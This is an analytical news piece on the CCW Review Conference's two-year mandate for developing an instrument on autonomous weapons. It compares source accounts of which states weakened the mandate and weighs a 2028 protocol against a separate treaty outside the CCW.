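The CCW's members meet every five years to review the treaty, and their seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a mandate to complete the negotiations within one year.

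Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate". The others accepted "develop" instead, which some English accounts give as "elaborate". "Negotiate" would have suggested a commitment to produce a treaty, while "develop" allows the expert group to draft a text first and argue about its legal force later. Under the new two-year mandate, the group can recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

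Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker mandate:

- NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States.
- Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach.
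- LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia actively obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the talks, while the United States didn't support binding rules.

These accounts are compatible, since a state can oppose a treaty without delaying the meeting. They don't show which delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Under the consensus rule, a government that privately disliked the proposal could stay quiet and let another government take the blame.

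States' positions in September offer some further evidence. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and spoke of the work needed to develop an instrument. India wanted enough time for structured deliberations. The outcome is much closer to these requests than to a one-year negotiation. Austria and Switzerland had warned that another round of discussion alone would be inadequate, and the reference to developing an instrument partly addressed their concern.

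Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the CCW's existing rules.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised it for not establishing the steps needed to adopt new rules. Nakamitsu has a point, because no earlier mandate had required the group to develop an instrument. The campaigners' criticism is more relevant to armies buying weapons now, because the mandate does not restrict what they may build or use before 2028.

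### A protocol or a separate treaty

The expert group could recommend a protocol in 2028, and the CCW's members could then adopt it by consensus. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, because states agreed on it before armies had used such lasers widely. But autonomous weapons have many more military uses than blinding lasers, and some governments already depend on weapons with autonomous functions.

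Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members, if they number at least 18, to call a conference on a new protocol. This could overcome an objection to starting negotiations, but states would probably still insist on consensus before adopting the result. Switzerland would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. For example, a short protocol might ban the weapons that nearly everyone considers unlawful, with a separate declaration on testing and training. That seems the most realistic way to get a binding text through the CCW, though Russia's position in September left little room even for this.

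States that want stricter rules than the CCW will agree to can negotiate a treaty outside it, as they have done twice. In 1996 the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, which they completed in 1997. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, Norway led separate talks that produced a ban in 2008. In both cases supporters could set a high standard because no opponent had a veto.

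The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. Such a ban can still influence countries outside it by making a weapon harder to buy, finance or use alongside allies. That would be more difficult with autonomous weapons, because several of the countries likely to stay out are leading developers. Members' commitment can also weaken when they feel threatened, as the European withdrawals from the landmine treaty show.

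Copying the earlier treaties would also need care. The December 2025 draft of the CCW elements let states keep prohibited autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), the chair took this exception from the cluster munitions treaty, but participants complained that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. Even with those duties, compliance would be harder to verify for drones, because a government can destroy its cluster bombs in front of witnesses, but it could delete a search mode from its drones and reinstall it the next day.

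A separate treaty could also divide the governments that now support binding rules. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but has warned against moving them out of the CCW, because competing forums could deepen divisions between states. South Africa and other governments will have to decide whether to wait for the expert group's recommendation, even though a single objection could still block a protocol in 2028.
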